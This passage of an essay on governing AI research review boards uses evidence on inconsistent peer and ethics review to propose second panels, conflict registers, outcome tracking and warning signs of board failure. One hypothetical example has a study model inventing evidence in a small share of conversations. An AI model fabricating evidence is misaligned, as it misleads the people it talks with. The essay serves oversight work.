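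In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same 882 papers without telling either committee. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of the papers. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

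The two committees' ethical concerns overlapped even less. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. This matters for a safety board because it can't investigate a problem that none of its reviewers has raised.

*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes a similar pattern among 15 English health research committees that considered the same trial of Chinese herbal medicine. Nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one, and the minutes often didn't make clear why a committee chose one over the other. The committees raised 130 different issues, but only eight of them came up in more than half of the committees. An AI board that compared only verdicts would miss most of this disagreement, so it should also compare the panels' lists of concerns.

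Those committees knew they were taking part in an exercise. In another, 12 committees reviewed a trial involving premature babies without knowing that others had the same application. According to *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, the organisers kept this secret by choosing committees that didn't share an administrator and confiding in any administrator who recognised the application. Nine committees eventually approved the trial. The other three refused because it would enrol babies unless their parents opted out, which they considered unethical. More technical knowledge would probably not have settled that disagreement.

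For A's proposal, the three reserves could form a second panel with five other lay members. In a pool of 12, members would soon find out that second panels exist, but the board can still stop each panel from seeing the other's conclusions. The board could afford to review one case in ten this way. It should decide in advance what to do when the panels disagree, and the safest rule is to delay approval until someone has examined the second panel's concerns.

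The board should also compare the rate of disagreement with the rate expected by chance. If each panel approves 80% of cases, two panels voting at random would disagree on 32% of them (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Two panels that approve everything would never disagree, so perfect agreement is not necessarily a good sign.

### Registers and later reversals

Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. A review board's register should also list every recusal and waiver by case, with the kind of tie and the name of any replacement. Outsiders could then see whether a board keeps losing its only model evaluator to recusals, or keeps granting waivers to the same person.

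Evaluation reports on AI models have rarely given the evaluators' backgrounds or explained how they were chosen and paid. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 such reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their backgrounds. Seventeen had nothing on how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and the other three had little. Some evaluators have since begun to disclose more. METR, for example, discloses its free use of models.

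A register can also reveal undeclared conflicts. If the 12 hypothetical experts each have a conflict in 40% of cases, the board should expect nearly five recusals per case. If a year passed without any, either the estimate was badly wrong or members weren't declaring their conflicts.

Someone has to check that the entries are true. GAO's investigators also registered a fake ethics board with the US health department. Kutz reported that the department had three employees to process about 300 registrations and 300 related applications a month. The employees didn't check whether the information was true. An AI board could ask an outside auditor to compare a random sample of declarations with members' employment records and publications.

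The board should also record what happens after each decision. For A's study, it might predict that fewer than 2% of participants will complain and that the model will invent evidence in fewer than 1% of conversations. If 10% complain, the board should find out which member or method was wrong. It should also record every approval it later withdraws and every condition it drops. The company may have changed the model since the review, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the board made a mistake. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their conclusions, which would make it easier to tell whether the model changed or the review was mistaken.

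Later results, however, can reveal that the board approved a harmful study but not that it refused a harmless one, because a refused study never takes place. The board can partly correct for this by sending some refusals, as well as approvals, to a second panel.

### Signs of failure

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation, but each is a good reason to look at the board's files:

- The board imposes identical conditions on every case. Standard conditions are fine for similar studies, but a persuasion experiment and a cybersecurity test should not need the same safeguards.
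- The experts never disagree. They may have similar backgrounds, or may be settling their differences before the lay members arrive.
- Most requested changes concern wording. The IRB that approved GAO's device improved the consent form and did little else.
- Nobody checks the developer's claims. The minutes should show at least one fact that the board confirmed from another source.
- Reviews take very little time. GAO found in 1996 that some IRBs spent only one or two minutes on each study.
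- Waivers go repeatedly to the same expert, or recusals always remove the same specialty.
- The board advertises its speed. GAO's fake ethics board promised "Fast Approval!", and a company that was already running trials of invasive surgery sent it a proposal.

If a board fails, another body has to take over its cases. Coast IRB, which approved the fictitious device in GAO's test, announced that it would close after receiving a warning letter from the FDA. It had about 300 active trials to transfer to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*. An AI board should agree in advance which body would take over its files, and developers' contracts should allow that body to see them. The new reviewers should first recheck the approvals for ongoing studies and models still in use, since the weaknesses that made the board fail may have affected those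 decisions.
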